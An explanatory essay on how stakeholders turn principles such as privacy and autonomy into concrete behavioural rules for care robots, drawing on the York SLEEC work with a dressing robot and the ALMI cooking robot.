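# Eliciting Behavioural Rules for Autonomous Systems from Stakeholders, with the Capabilities and Measures Each Rule Needs

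## Why abstract principles must become rules a machine can follow

Researchers are developing robots that help people at home to dress, cook and stay safe. Under guidelines on artificial intelligence, such systems should observe norms such as "respect the user's privacy". Engineers cannot program this norm until someone specifies when it applies, what the robot must sense to recognise that situation, and what it must then do or not do. Elicitation is the guided process in which stakeholders work out these details and record them as requirements, here in the form of rules.

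A robot that dresses its user might be told to respect the user's privacy, which could concern the window, the robot's cameras, the health data from the user's watch or the video link to a support team. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, separate intrusion on a person who is partly undressed from the mishandling of personal information. Breaching a social or cultural norm may cause embarrassment, while breaching a legal one may lead to a civil action. The instruction to respect privacy gives the robot no way to choose among these meanings. Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, use a much narrower rule as an example. If the user is undressed and asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot must not open them. A machine can follow this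 rule if it can recognise the request, tell whether the user is undressed, and operate the curtains.

Other machines need different rules for the same principle. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) require a firefighting drone to sound an alarm within two seconds when its camera starts recording and a person is nearby. A later warning might come after the recording has already violated the person's privacy. *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, a rule set in the online Normative Requirements Repository, forbids a home-care robot to show its data history unless the person is authorised. These rules cannot be deduced from the word "privacy", because each records a decision about what privacy requires of one machine in one setting.

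### The basic terms

A *principle*, such as privacy, dignity or the avoidance of harm, is a general idea that guides conduct across many areas of life. A *rule*, such as the curtain rule, states what a particular system must or must not do when something happens. Such rules constrain how a system behaves as conditions change but, according to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), do not set its overall objectives. For example, the curtain rule does not tell the robot to dress anybody.

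A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests or expertise bear on the system, such as the person who needs help putting on a shirt, the carer who used to help, or the lawyer who knows the data-protection rules. *Elicitation* includes asking these people what privacy is supposed to protect in the user's home. A *capability* is something the system can perceive or do, described without saying how engineers build it. "Open and close the curtains" is a capability, whichever motor moves them.

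The rules refer to capabilities as events and measures. An *event* is something the system notices or brings about at a particular moment, such as a smoke alarm, a user's request or the robot's own call for help. A *measure* is a value the system reads when a rule needs it, such as the room temperature or whether the user is undressed. The word does not mean a precaution here, as it does in "privacy measures".

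In their 2025 article, Getir Yaman and colleagues define a measure as a query whose answer is always immediately available. This is a modest assumption for temperature, but a harder one for their own example of a user's distress, which the system may have to infer from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice together. A rule about distress is as easy to write as one about temperature, whether or not a robot can detect distress reliably.

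Townsend and colleagues give two reasons for using rules rather than leaving each decision to the machine's own judgement: machine learning could not yet handle highly context-dependent ethical dilemmas, and people are likely to want assurance before they entrust elderly relatives or children to a robot. The first reason describes the technology of 2022 and is now dated. The second has held up better, because a carer or a regulator can read a written rule, object to it, and ask whether the robot obeys it.

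They also say that a set of privacy rules puts certain features of the principle of privacy into practice and need not capture all of it. They do not think anyone can derive the rules mechanically. Working out what a principle requires in a new setting takes judgement, and may lead people to revise the principle itself.

### Five kinds of norm

The York group sorts the relevant norms into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural ones, abbreviated as SLEEC. Townsend and colleagues illustrate the categories by following one norm, dignity in adult care, through all five.

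| Kind of norm | What it asks of a care service | What a robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Respect and support the user's personal and social identity | Address the user by a preferred title, such as Professor or Rabbi |
| Legal | Secure the user's privacy, autonomy, independence and involvement in the community | Keep sensitive personal information confidential unless the user permits disclosure |
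| Ethical | Let users choose the care and support they receive | Let users do what they prefer to do themselves, such as making tea |
| Empathetic | Treat users with compassion and help them use the skills they have | Make it easier to move around, for example by leaving doors open |
| Cultural | Help users keep to a religiously mandated way of life | Include help with religious vestments in the care routine |

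The legal entry comes from English health and social care regulations, and the others come from professional guidance and research. The actions in the right-hand column are not yet complete rules, because none has a specified trigger and only the legal one has an exception. For example, an open door helps a user move about but exposes a user who is getting dressed, so somebody still has to specify when the door should be open.

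Townsend and colleagues deliberately keep the boundaries between the five categories loose. They use the labels to widen the search for concerns, and a single action may fall under several. Empathy is a special case because they regard it as a human capacity for noticing whether things are going well or badly for someone else. They think designers need this capacity, but they do not expect to build it into a robot. An "empathetic rule" therefore records what people with that capacity would want the robot to do.

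### Two robots

Townsend and colleagues developed their method using the example of an assisted-dressing robot. The robot works in the home of a person who has difficulty dressing alone, where it picks up garments and puts them on the user. It uses cameras to estimate the user's posture and the path of their limbs. It understands speech, talks, has a touch screen, and can control the lights and curtains through the home automation system. The user wears a smart watch that supplies biometric data and detects falls, and the robot can contact a remote support team. Its second job is to monitor the user's well-being, as a human carer would do without instruction. The Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)* describes a similar robot that also reminds people to take medication and offers company.

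The Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI) project adapted TIAGo, a wheeled, one-armed robot made by PAL Robotics, to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its main task is helping with cooking. According to the University of Toronto's description of the project, the robot gives spoken step-by-step instructions, fetches ingredients and utensils, and reminds the user where to find items it cannot reach or handle itself. Its arm reaches 87 centimetres and lifts three kilograms. The robot should also call for help if it finds the user lying on the floor or if a smoke alarm goes off. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, report that the project chose these uses with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

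### Who takes part

A human carer closes the curtains before helping someone undress, asks permission before starting, and checks that the room is warm enough. The carer considers these steps part of the job, but an engineer who thinks of the job as getting a sleeve over an arm could build a dressing robot that does none of them. Lawyers notice other requirements. Drawing on the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal, Townsend and colleagues note that if the robot uses emotion-recognition software to detect distress, there may be a legal duty to tell the user so.

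They therefore recommend a wide range of participants: users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, developers, designers, ethicists, philosophers, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. Engineers are still essential because they know what the machine can do. According to Calinescu and colleagues, people without technical training propose requirements that nobody can implement, while engineers overlook the finer points of the norms.

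Bringing everyone together does not guarantee agreement. Townsend and colleagues say that further talk may expose deeper disagreement than anyone had suspected. They value participation chiefly because it makes the resulting rules legitimate, which sets a high standard for who should take part. Practice can fall short of that standard. The Normative Requirements Repository lists four authors for ALMI's rules, with backgrounds in computer science, engineering, psychology and law. It lists no carer or user among them, although such people had helped to choose the robot's tasks.

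### What ordinary requirements methods are said to lack

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that establishes what a system has to do and how well, already deals with qualities such as security and dependability. But Calinescu and colleagues claim that its traditional methods are "ill-equipped" to deal with privacy and dignity. In their view, these methods cannot effectively engage such a wide range of technical and non-technical people, do not work at the level of abstraction at which principles are stated, and handle subtle conflicts among norms poorly. They add that the methods do not guarantee that the requirements are free of faults or that the finished system complies with them.

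This claim comes from researchers who are offering an alternative, and their article argues for it without testing older methods against the new one. Earlier papers from the same line of work were milder. Townsend and colleagues meant their process to fit inside existing requirements methods, next to the work on performance and security. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) concede that stakeholders often lack technical expertise in other projects too. They find it distinctive that the experts' backgrounds are so far apart and that the requirements so often contain exceptions and time limits, which make it hard to see what a set of rules jointly demands. The gap therefore seems real but narrower than "ill-equipped" suggests, and other methods for drawing norms out of stakeholders exist.

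### From the 2022 process to the 2026 one

Townsend and colleagues at the University of York began this work with an elicitation process that takes stakeholders from principles to rules with exceptions. In 2023 Getir Yaman and colleagues added a structured, English-like language for writing the rules, designed with ethicists, lawyers and people from health and social care, and a first tool that compares rules two at a time. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023), by another group, translates the rules into formal logic so that standard reasoning software can process them. In 2024 Feng and colleagues, at Toronto and York, introduced a tool that checks a rule set as a whole. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues reworked that tool's interface and explanations in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), after stakeholders had found them hard to use. In 2026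 Calinescu and colleagues combined these methods and tools into a process covering a system's whole development. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) is a tutorial on the methods and tools, and it returns to the dressing robot.

One of ALMI's simpler rules can illustrate all five stages of the 2026 process. When a mealtime arrives, the robot must remind the user within ten minutes unless the user is occupied, in which case it should do so later.

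1. Capability specification. The team lists what the robot can perceive and do, in terms that non-engineers can follow. For this rule it needs a timer that signals mealtimes, a way to notify the user, a way to postpone the reminder, and a way to check whether the user is busy.
2. Elicitation. Stakeholders start from principles, here the user's welfare and autonomy, and arrive at the rule with its exception.
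3. Checking. Software looks for faults in the whole rule set, such as two rules that the robot cannot both obey, and the stakeholders repair them.
4. Implementation. Engineers tie each term in the rule to something in the actual robot. They also build the rule into the data that train it and into controls that constrain its actions while it runs.
5. Verification. Before deployment, engineers use formal methods to establish whether the robot's design obeys the rules.

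Work at any stage may send the team back to an earlier one. If the team still cannot complete a stage after going back, it cancels the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider this a good result because it keeps a system that could violate norms out of use. The whole process is a proposal, which they illustrate with ALMI.

The 2022 process also has five stages, from choosing principles to refining rules with exceptions, but all of them fall within elicitation, the second stage of the later scheme. Townsend and colleagues assumed that the robot's functional capabilities were already known, although they expected elicitation to show that some were missing. Calinescu and colleagues give capabilities a separate stage before rule-writing, because a capability can create a normative problem as well as solve one. For example, a camera that lets a robot notice a fall also lets it film the person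 who fell.

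## Listing what the system can sense and do

Townsend and colleagues get their first list of capabilities by talking to roboticists who understand the robot's planned hardware and software. Carers and lawyers need this list because they can hardly say how a robot might intrude on someone without knowing what it can see, hear and move. The robot may breach norms through the same capabilities it uses to deliver its service.

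Carers can often learn little from a component's name, so the list pairs each component with what it enables. For example, the name "support interface" doesn't make clear that the component sends sound and pictures from the user's home to a team elsewhere.

Calinescu and colleagues say that a system's capabilities come from its sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts with which a robot acts on its surroundings), and also from communication channels, data held by third parties and AI services that the system uses. A care robot can therefore respond to a smoke alarm on the ceiling if the alarm can send it a signal. Engineers also don't need to fit a thermometer for a rule about room temperature if the robot can find out the temperature in another way.

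To list what the robot can sense and do, the team has to understand its mission, the hardware it will probably run on and the normative frameworks that apply to it. The team writes the list informally and adds use cases, which are short accounts of a person using the system to get something done. A carer can question or object to a use case such as "The robot reminds the user to add the pasta once the water boils", but not to an entry that only says "speech synthesis".

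### The dressing robot's components

Townsend and colleagues give the following inventory for the assisted-dressing robot.

| Component | What it enables |
|---|---|
| Cameras | Estimate the user's posture and the path of their limbs; assess health |
| Smart watch | Assess health; detect falls |
| Audio speaker | Give the user instructions; explain what the robot is doing |
| Voice recognition | Understand spoken requests; obtain the user's assent |
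| Touch screen | Accept commands; obtain assent; show a member of the support team |
| Support interface | Send voice and video from the user to the support team |
| Home automation interface | Read the temperature in the house; switch lights on and off; open and close the curtains |

Some capabilities have a backup. For example, a user who cannot speak clearly can still give assent on the touch screen. But only the watch detects falls. A user who takes it off to put on a tight sleeve loses that protection unless the engineers also enable the cameras to detect falls.

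How finely the roboticists divide up the robot's actions also matters. The robot's developers list voice calls and video calls to the support team separately. A single entry, "contact support", would have hidden the choice between them, which matters to someone who is half undressed when the robot calls. According to Townsend and colleagues, the robot has a voice-only call because of that possibility.

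The phrase "assess health" is too broad in the same way. According to a passage elsewhere in the article, the robot may use machine learning to detect distress in the user's speech and facial expressions. A lawyer who saw only the table could miss this, and so miss the possible legal duty to tell the user about emotion-recognition software.

The inventory also has gaps. It omits the actuators that pick up clothes and put them on the user, although dressing the user is the reason for having the robot. It also lacks a way to tell whether the user is undressed, which the rule about opening the curtains depends on. The cameras could presumably detect this, but that is a different task from estimating posture. Another rule that Feng and colleagues use for the same robot requires it to start dressing the user within ten minutes of a request unless the curtains are open. The inventory includes moving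 the curtains but not checking whether they are open. These omissions may only reflect the brevity of an illustration, but an engineer could easily make similar ones in a real project, and checking a few sample rules against the list would expose them.

### Capabilities that raise norms and capabilities that norms demand

Calinescu and colleagues list a capability if it makes a norm relevant or if the robot needs it to satisfy a norm. A camera that recognises the residents of a care home makes privacy relevant, both for the residents and for anyone else who walks past. The robot needs a communication channel with support staff because the duty of care implies that, if it can identify that a patient is unwell, it should also be able to get help.

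On this reasoning, giving a robot a new sense can give it new obligations. Suppose a robot's camera can detect falls. The robot then needs a way to call for help, so its engineers add a video link. The link could show strangers a person lying on the bathroom floor, so someone must decide when it may carry video. Both the camera and the link help the robot fulfil its duty of care but create a privacy problem, which makes them hard to classify as either risky or protective.

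How engineers build a capability can change which norms are relevant to it. Townsend and colleagues compare a motion sensor that uses infrared or ultrasound with one that uses a camera. Either lets the robot detect somebody moving, but the camera raises greater privacy concerns because it also takes pictures. If engineers list the capability only as "detect motion", stakeholders cannot see the difference.

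The usual definition requires a capability to be described without saying how it is built. This keeps technical detail away from people who do not need it, but a privacy lawyer would ask for that detail. Townsend and colleagues' inventory avoids the problem by naming the component beside each capability. Calinescu and colleagues' list for the ALMI robot has an entry called HumanOnFloor, without naming the component that detects the person. The University of Toronto describes a 3D camera on the robot's head that detects objects and people, which would be relevant to anyone deciding whether the robot may enter the bathroom.

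Replacing the camera with a less intrusive sensor makes sense for functions that only need to detect that somebody is there. A simple motion sensor would not be enough for the dressing robot, which needs to follow the user's limbs to guide a sleeve.

The need for norms is less obvious with other capabilities. To fetch ingredients, the ALMI robot builds a map of where household items are kept and maintains it over a long period. The robot's engineers need this map for navigation and fetching, but the robot's rules in the Normative Requirements Repository list the event for updating it under privacy. Speech can also be a problem. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, describes how the robot asks a person who is blocking its path to "please move to the left". The request is meant to prevent a collision, but it may be less welcome to someone who has difficulty moving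 and is standing in their own kitchen. Reading "voice output" on a list of capabilities would not bring that situation to mind.

### The ALMI use cases

The ALMI project consulted users and carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona, who helped define one use case for cooking and one for emergencies (a fall or a fire).

In the cooking use case, the user prepares a simple pasta dish. According to the University of Toronto, the robot must follow the user's progress to give each instruction at the right moment, and repeat instructions when necessary. It must also cope with interruptions. The user may answer the phone, the power may fail, or the user may accidentally switch off the light, leaving the robot unable to see. If the robot cannot make the situation safe by itself, it must raise an alert.

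Anyone planning these tasks would identify most of the capabilities they require. Calinescu and colleagues found five others by thinking about norms. Their partial list follows, with the origin of each entry.

| Capability | What it provides | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| MealTime | A timer signals that the scheduled mealtime has come | Norms |
| InformUser | The robot has the user notified | Norms |
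| userOccupied | The robot checks whether the user is doing something personal that it should not interrupt | Norms |
| RemindLater | The robot postpones the notice | Norms |
| HumanOnFloor | The robot detects a person on the floor | Emergency task |
| SmokeDetectorAlarm | The smoke alarm goes off | Emergency task |
| CallEmergencySupport | The robot calls for help | Emergency task |
| humanAssents | The robot checks whether the user agrees to the call | Norms |

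Calinescu and colleagues trace the four mealtime entries to autonomy and beneficence, the principle of doing good to the user. They do not say which entry serves which principle, but the timer and the notice seem to serve beneficence, since a person with a cognitive impairment may forget to eat. Checking whether the user is busy, and waiting if so, seems to serve autonomy because it leaves the user in charge of their own time. The check for assent came from knowledge of wider AI frameworks, which for this robot include UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's data-protection law.

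The two origins are less distinct than they appear in the table. The cooking task already required the robot to notice when a phone call interrupted the user, so that it could resume the recipe safely. The robot could use much the same perception to avoid interrupting the call with news about lunch. Thinking about norms sometimes leads a team to a new use for an ability it had already planned, so meeting ethicists' demands may take less work than engineers fear.

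The full ALMI rule set in the Normative Requirements Repository is much larger, with 40 events and 15 measures before later corrections. Many of the additions concern manners. The robot asks how much detail the user wants in the instructions, speaks as "we" while giving them, and takes the user's own practices into account when it makes a suggestion. An existing speech system might handle some of this without new hardware. Other entries require further capabilities. In one, the robot opens the windows as part of its response to a fire, though neither the repository's description of the robot nor the University of Toronto's mentions any means of doing so. Another depends on the robot recognising when the user has become unpredictable, which even an experienced carer might not be able to define.

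An entry in such a file therefore doesn't show that the robot has the capability. Stefanakos describes tests, in simulation and with a TIAGo robot in a home-like setting, of moving between rooms, fetching objects and keeping clear of people. The tests did not address whether the robot could tell that a user was busy or had agreed to a call. The list was also incomplete, because it let the robot detect the user's assent but included no event for asking for it. The rule-writers added that event only after a check revealed a conflict.

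### Whether to begin with the machine

Townsend and colleagues take the robot's capabilities as known before rule-writing starts. This follows ordinary requirements engineering, which develops qualities such as security together with the functions they apply to. They also want to avoid pointless rules, such as one about facial recognition for a robot that cannot recognise faces.

The list influences the discussion before anyone writes a rule. In this process, stakeholders choose the relevant principles "in light of the agent's capabilities" and the setting in which it will work, so what the roboticists mention at the start can affect which values the others think to discuss.

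Kolyakov and colleagues followed the same order in a study of their rule-checking tool. An ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and five other participants each worked from a description of a system's capabilities and wrote normative requirements for it. This discourages participants from demanding things the system could never do and gives them something definite to react to. For example, a psychologist is unlikely to worry about a robot's long-term map of the kitchen cupboards without being told that it has one.

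The main danger is that people treat the list as the limit of what they may ask for. In the inventory above, the dressing robot can obtain assent by voice or touch screen. Some users may be unable to use either, for example after a stroke, and may object to being dressed by pulling an arm away. A participant who took the inventory as given might write careful rules about spoken refusal and never mention refusal by movement. The Normative Requirements Repository describes a similar dressing robot as interpreting "verbal and non-verbal commands", so a group that started from that description would be more likely to think of it. The robot might not need new hardware, because its cameras already follow the user's limbs and might be able to detect this kind of refusal if someone asked the engineers for it.

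Townsend and colleagues recognise part of this problem, since they expect elicitation to show that some capabilities are missing. But the team will notice and add a missing capability only if somebody states the need for it. For example, if a stakeholder writes a rule about non-verbal refusal, an engineer will notice that the robot cannot detect it, and the team can add a way to do so. Software that looks for faults in the rules will not help much with unstated needs, since it works from the rules and concerns that people have given it.

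ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a care robot for people living at home, started instead with the needs of patients and caregivers. Its researchers drew on published work and on care provision in four countries to identify these needs, then took the results to user groups. From this they wrote a scenario of what the robot should do. They then considered what their robot, the Care-O-bot 3, could do and how far they could develop it, and turned the scenario into system requirements.

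This order lets people state a need before anyone has told them that the machine cannot meet it. If the engineers then leave it out, the omission is at least a decision that others can question. However, some participants will spend time on wishes that are never fulfilled, and may feel misled. ACCOMPANY is also only a partial counterexample, because its researchers mainly sought useful functions rather than norms, and they already had a particular robot in mind.

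The ALMI project mixed the two orders. Users and carers helped to define the tasks, and researchers later added capabilities because of norms they had considered, although the rules were supposed to start from the list of capabilities. Calinescu and colleagues present the completed list as an example of the first stage's output, but they attribute its four mealtime entries to research done after the use cases were chosen. The written process partly allows for norms to influence the list, since under it the team should know the relevant normative frameworks while still listing capabilities.

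Even the dressing robot's inventory probably reflects the habits of human carers as well as engineering considerations, since a machine can dress someone without controlling the curtains or reading the room temperature.

None of these researchers tried both orders with comparable groups of stakeholders, so their studies don't show how many needs go unmentioned when people see the list of capabilities first. The team can reduce this risk with little extra work by asking users and carers, before anyone sees the list, to describe how a good human helper does the job, including what the helper notices and when the helper stops. The roboticists can then go through the answers one by one and say which of these things the machine can do.

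## Deriving a first rule from a principle

Stakeholders can see from a list of capabilities what the dressing robot can do, but not what it ought to do. In Townsend and colleagues' method, stakeholders first choose the principles that matter for this robot in this setting. They then find a *proxy* for each principle, a concrete stand-in that the robot can act on, and link the proxies to the robot's capabilities. For example, one proxy for autonomy is waiting for the user to agree before starting. The stakeholders use these links to write *preliminary rules* of the form "when this happens, do that", and add exceptions later.

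### Where the principles come from

Townsend and colleagues begin with a list of seven duties that the British philosopher W. D. Ross published in 1930: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (righting one's own wrongs), gratitude, non-maleficence (not harming others), benevolence, self-improvement and justice.

Ross called these *prima facie* duties. Each is a consideration that always counts for or against an act, although other duties may outweigh it. In *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, Skelton (2024) describes someone who has promised to attend a faculty meeting but could help accident victims instead. Helping is probably right, but the promise still counts, and Ross thought that a person who breaks a promise for a good reason must make up for it somehow.

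According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, Ross later treated justice and self-improvement as parts of a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which left five duties. He did not claim that his list was complete. Townsend and colleagues keep all seven because they want the widest coverage. They point out that a utilitarian who derives the whole list from benevolence still accepts the other duties and denies only that they are fundamental. A lawyer and a carer can therefore use the list without settling which duties are fundamental.

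Medical ethics has a shorter list of four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* takes them from a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Some philosophers want to add explicability for autonomous systems, so that people can understand what a system does and why.

Townsend and colleagues also draw on human-rights instruments, legislation, professional codes and AI guidelines. For cultural norms, they suggest religious doctrine, customs, cultural texts and the testimony of a community's members and leaders. They consider ethical theory, community engagement, domain experts and members of the public relevant to all five kinds of norm. Consultation matters most where nobody has written the norm down. For example, the law prescribes in some detail how to process personal data, but no statute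 defines what counts as being presentably dressed.

Townsend and colleagues select four principles for the dressing robot. Beneficence means the robot should benefit the user, and non-maleficence means it should not harm them physically or psychologically. Autonomy is people's effective capacity to make decisions that matter in their own lives. Privacy covers intrusion on the user's space and the handling of their data.

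Only two of these four come from Ross, and both are also on the bioethics list. His other duties could have been useful. Ross counted not lying as part of fidelity, which would apply to a robot that tells its user nobody is watching when the video link is open. Under reparation, a robot that has pinched someone's arm might have to apologise and report it. Justice matters less for a robot with one user than for one shared by several residents of a care home. Townsend and colleagues offer their selection as an illustration, so these omissions don't count against the method. Even so, a team would probably do well to go through the whole list and give a reason for each principle it drops.

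### Leaving the principles unranked

Townsend and colleagues deliberately do not say which principle comes first. They think a principle's importance depends on where the system works and what it is doing, so the same principle may apply differently in health care and in loan approval.

Ranking autonomy and preventing harm in a fixed order causes difficulty when a user refuses to take medicine or get dressed. If autonomy always came first, the robot would have to accept every refusal, however dangerous. If preventing harm always came first, it could override any refusal that carried some risk, including a refusal to change out of pyjamas in a cold house.

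Ross thought the duty not to harm people was more stringent than the duty to benefit them, and he gave promises considerable weight. In one of his examples, keeping a promise to Edward produces 100 units of good for him, and breaking it produces 101 for James. Ross thought one should keep the promise, although a much larger difference could justify breaking it. Skelton explains that some duties "normally" come before others in Ross's theory, but other duties can overrule any of them. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that Ross denied there was an algorithm for finding the most stringent duty. People can only consider the possible acts and the reasons for each.

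John Rawls objected that a theory with several principles and no reasonable criteria for weighing them is only "half a conception", because rational discussion stops when the principles conflict. This objection is more serious for a robot than for a person, because a person can weigh a promise against an accident when the accident happens, while a robot that follows rules needs the answer beforehand.

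Townsend and colleagues avoid a general ranking by having stakeholders weigh principles later, one rule at a time, as they write exceptions. Stakeholders can probably agree more easily on whether a half-dressed person's privacy outweighs their wish for daylight than on whether privacy outweighs autonomy. However, a group may weigh the same two principles differently in two similar rules without noticing.

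### Four questions about each principle

Stakeholders then discuss each principle in what Townsend and colleagues call a guided conversation, built around four questions. The researchers do not comment on each question separately, but privacy in the dressing example can show what each might bring out.

Asking "What is the scope and extent of the principle?" makes people decide whom and what it covers. Privacy might protect only the user, or also a visiting daughter whom the robot's cameras film. People can agree that privacy matters and still disagree about whether the daughter is entitled to it. *Medical ethics*, an article in the BMJ, likewise adds concern for scope to the four principles of bioethics.

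Stakeholders also ask what the essence of the principle is and what its parts are. Here they break privacy into parts, such as not being seen undressed and not having one's health data passed around. These parts need different rules, and a group that skipped this question might write thorough rules about data but forget that a person could be seen undressed through the window.

When stakeholders ask what the privacy principle is meant to protect in this use, they consider a person partway through dressing, near a window, in a room with a camera. A carer is likely to know more about this situation than a data-protection lawyer. The principle might protect the user's composure as much as any secret.

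The group still has to work out how the robot can apply the principle or its proxy with the capabilities it has. The engineers may say that it can close the curtains and call the support team without video, but that it cannot tell whether the bedroom door is open. That limitation gives the group a reason to ask for a new capability.

A group that started with this practical question, because its answers look most like rules, would tend to choose whatever the robot already detects well. If the group first discusses what privacy protects, it can at least notice when a convenient answer fails to protect those things.

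### The dressing robot's map

In the worked example, stakeholders take three principles and find two proxies for each.

For autonomy, the proxies are assent, where the user agrees to or refuses something the robot proposes, and instructions, where the user tells the robot what to do. In health care, "assent" often means agreement by someone who cannot give legally valid consent, but Townsend and colleagues use "consent or assent" as a single proxy. For privacy, the proxies are visual privacy, which concerns being seen while partly dressed, and informational privacy, which concerns data. For non-maleficence, they are preventing physical harm and preventing psychological harm.

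By this point, beneficence is no longer treated separately. The map's diagram combines it with non-maleficence, and the text describes both proxies in terms of preventing harm. A rule-writer who thinks only about preventing harm may overlook other ways to do someone good, such as helping them into a favourite jacket when a different one would have done them no harm.

The stakeholders next consider how each capability might affect each proxy. The table lists the links that Townsend and colleagues explain or that their sample rules depend on.

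| Capability | Proxies it may affect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recognition | Assent; instructions | The user can agree, refuse or give an order by speaking |
| Voice synthesis | Psychological harm | The robot can reassure the user |
| Voice call to support | Physical harm; psychological harm; visual privacy | The user can get help without being seen |
| Video call to support | Psychological harm; visual privacy | The support team can see a distressed user, dressed or not |
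| Control of the curtains | Instructions; visual privacy | The user may ask for daylight, but open curtains may expose them |

A link means that the capability could affect the principle, for better or worse, and that someone can write a preliminary rule about it. With five capabilities and six proxies there are 30 pairs, few enough for a group to discuss one by one. Discussing every pair is useful because some links are not obvious. An engineer might add a speaker so that the robot can announce what it is doing, but in the example it is the health professionals who connect the speaker with the user's psychological health.

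Townsend and colleagues suggest finding links by asking what a capability is for. They conclude that voice recognition is only for taking the user's instructions, and so link it to autonomy. Yet the robot may also listen for distress in the user's speech, which affects psychological harm and informational privacy, whatever the engineers wanted the microphone for. Stakeholders would find more links if they asked what else the component could pick up.

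### The first rules

By questioning the purpose of the capabilities further, the stakeholders arrive at preliminary rules. Townsend and colleagues give three examples:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them.
- When the robot cannot find a garment, it should inform the user.
- When the user is distressed and fully dressed, it should call support by video.

The curtain rule comes from instructions, one of the proxies for autonomy. It does not depend on whether the user is dressed, so it is not yet safe to use. Stakeholders add exceptions for that later. This first version records what autonomy alone would require, so anyone who restricts it can see what the user loses.

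Townsend and colleagues do not trace the garment rule to a proxy. The rule could serve autonomy, because a user who knows the blue shirt is missing can choose another. It might also prevent the worry of watching a robot search in silence. The reason affects what the robot should say. It should name the alternatives if the aim is to support a choice, but saying that it is still looking may be enough to prevent worry.

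The video rule addresses both psychological harm and visual privacy, and it already contains a condition. It does not cover a user who is both distressed and undressed. The voice-only call exists for this situation, so the obvious next step is to write a rule that uses it.

A preliminary rule often resembles an ordinary functional requirement. The rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* guides patients with diabetes through exercises and a strict diet. One of its rules begins as a requirement to show the next exercise one minute after the patient stops exercising, which any exercise app might do. The paper follows the Townsend process and bases this rule on beneficence, because physical activity is good for the patient. Recording that reason helps when a patient is in pain, because showing another exercise would no longer serve the rule's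 purpose.

Some principles are harder to turn into a rule of this kind. Another of Townsend and colleagues' examples, collecting only the minimum personal information, has no trigger and leaves an engineer to decide how much the minimum is. The proxy behind it, "sound data-protection practices", is not much more concrete than privacy itself. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, quote the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's complaint that people keep putting off the difficult part of ethics, translating theories and values into good practice. With a vague proxy, that translation still has to be done. The team would need something like "delete video of the user when dressing ends", and would have to ask whether anyone needs the video for longer.

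### What a proxy leaves out

A robot can get a user to agree without respecting their autonomy. It might ask every minute whether the user wants the grey shirt until they give in. Or it might ask once, politely, without mentioning that there are other shirts. In both cases, the user agrees without making much of a decision.

Adding instructions as a proxy helps because the user can ask for the blue shirt without waiting for a suggestion, but only if they know they can ask and the robot understands them. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital technology in farming, derives quite different requirements from the principle of autonomy. A system should always reveal the available options, give information about them and show their advantages and disadvantages. None of this follows from a requirement to obtain assent. For the dressing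 robot, it might mean showing the user what is in the wardrobe before asking anything. IoF2020 describes moving from values to requirements as a translation rather than a deduction, and here two reasonable translations of the same principle have almost nothing in common.

The proxy can also fail by stopping the robot when autonomy gives it no reason to stop. In Calinescu and colleagues' rule for the ALMI home-care robot, the robot must not call emergency support for someone on the floor who has not assented. But an unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule treats their silence as a refusal and forbids the call when they may need it most. Respect for autonomy doesn't require this, because the person has made no decision for the robot to respect.

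One of Townsend and colleagues' sample rules uses a cruder proxy, selecting a garment according to the user's "cultural dress-preference type" and "gender type". The rule is meant to be culturally sensitive, but the robot would be acting on a category. Two women of the same religion may dress differently, and the same woman may dress differently for a wedding than for gardening. Townsend and colleagues let the user override the choice, which prevents the worst results, but anyone who does not fit their assigned type would still have to correct the robot, perhaps every morning. Asking people what they like to wear would be a better starting point, and the cultural information could help when they cannot answer.

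Townsend and colleagues accept that privacy rules do not capture all of privacy, but argue that marking off part of a principle makes it manageable and so helps to protect it. I think this is right as far as it goes, since a carer can check whether the robot asked before lifting an arm but could hardly test whether it "respected autonomy". The danger is that a manager will later take a report that the robot obtained assent in every trial as proof that it respects autonomy.

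Stakeholders may catch a bad proxy in later stages, when they check each preliminary rule against the principles themselves. They may see, for example, that a rule about assent does little for autonomy. However, this check will not reveal a proxy that nobody proposed, such as choice of clothing.

### Who chooses the proxy

In Townsend and colleagues' account, the stakeholders choose, but the dressing example is a proof of concept, and they describe no particular group that made these choices. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes preliminary rules for a rehabilitation robot that the researchers wrote and then refined with feedback from outside experts. Commenting on a draft is easier than starting from nothing, but the researchers had presumably already decided what would count as benefiting a patient. An expert who sees a rule about the next exercise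 may question the one-minute rest without questioning whether finishing the exercises is the right aim.

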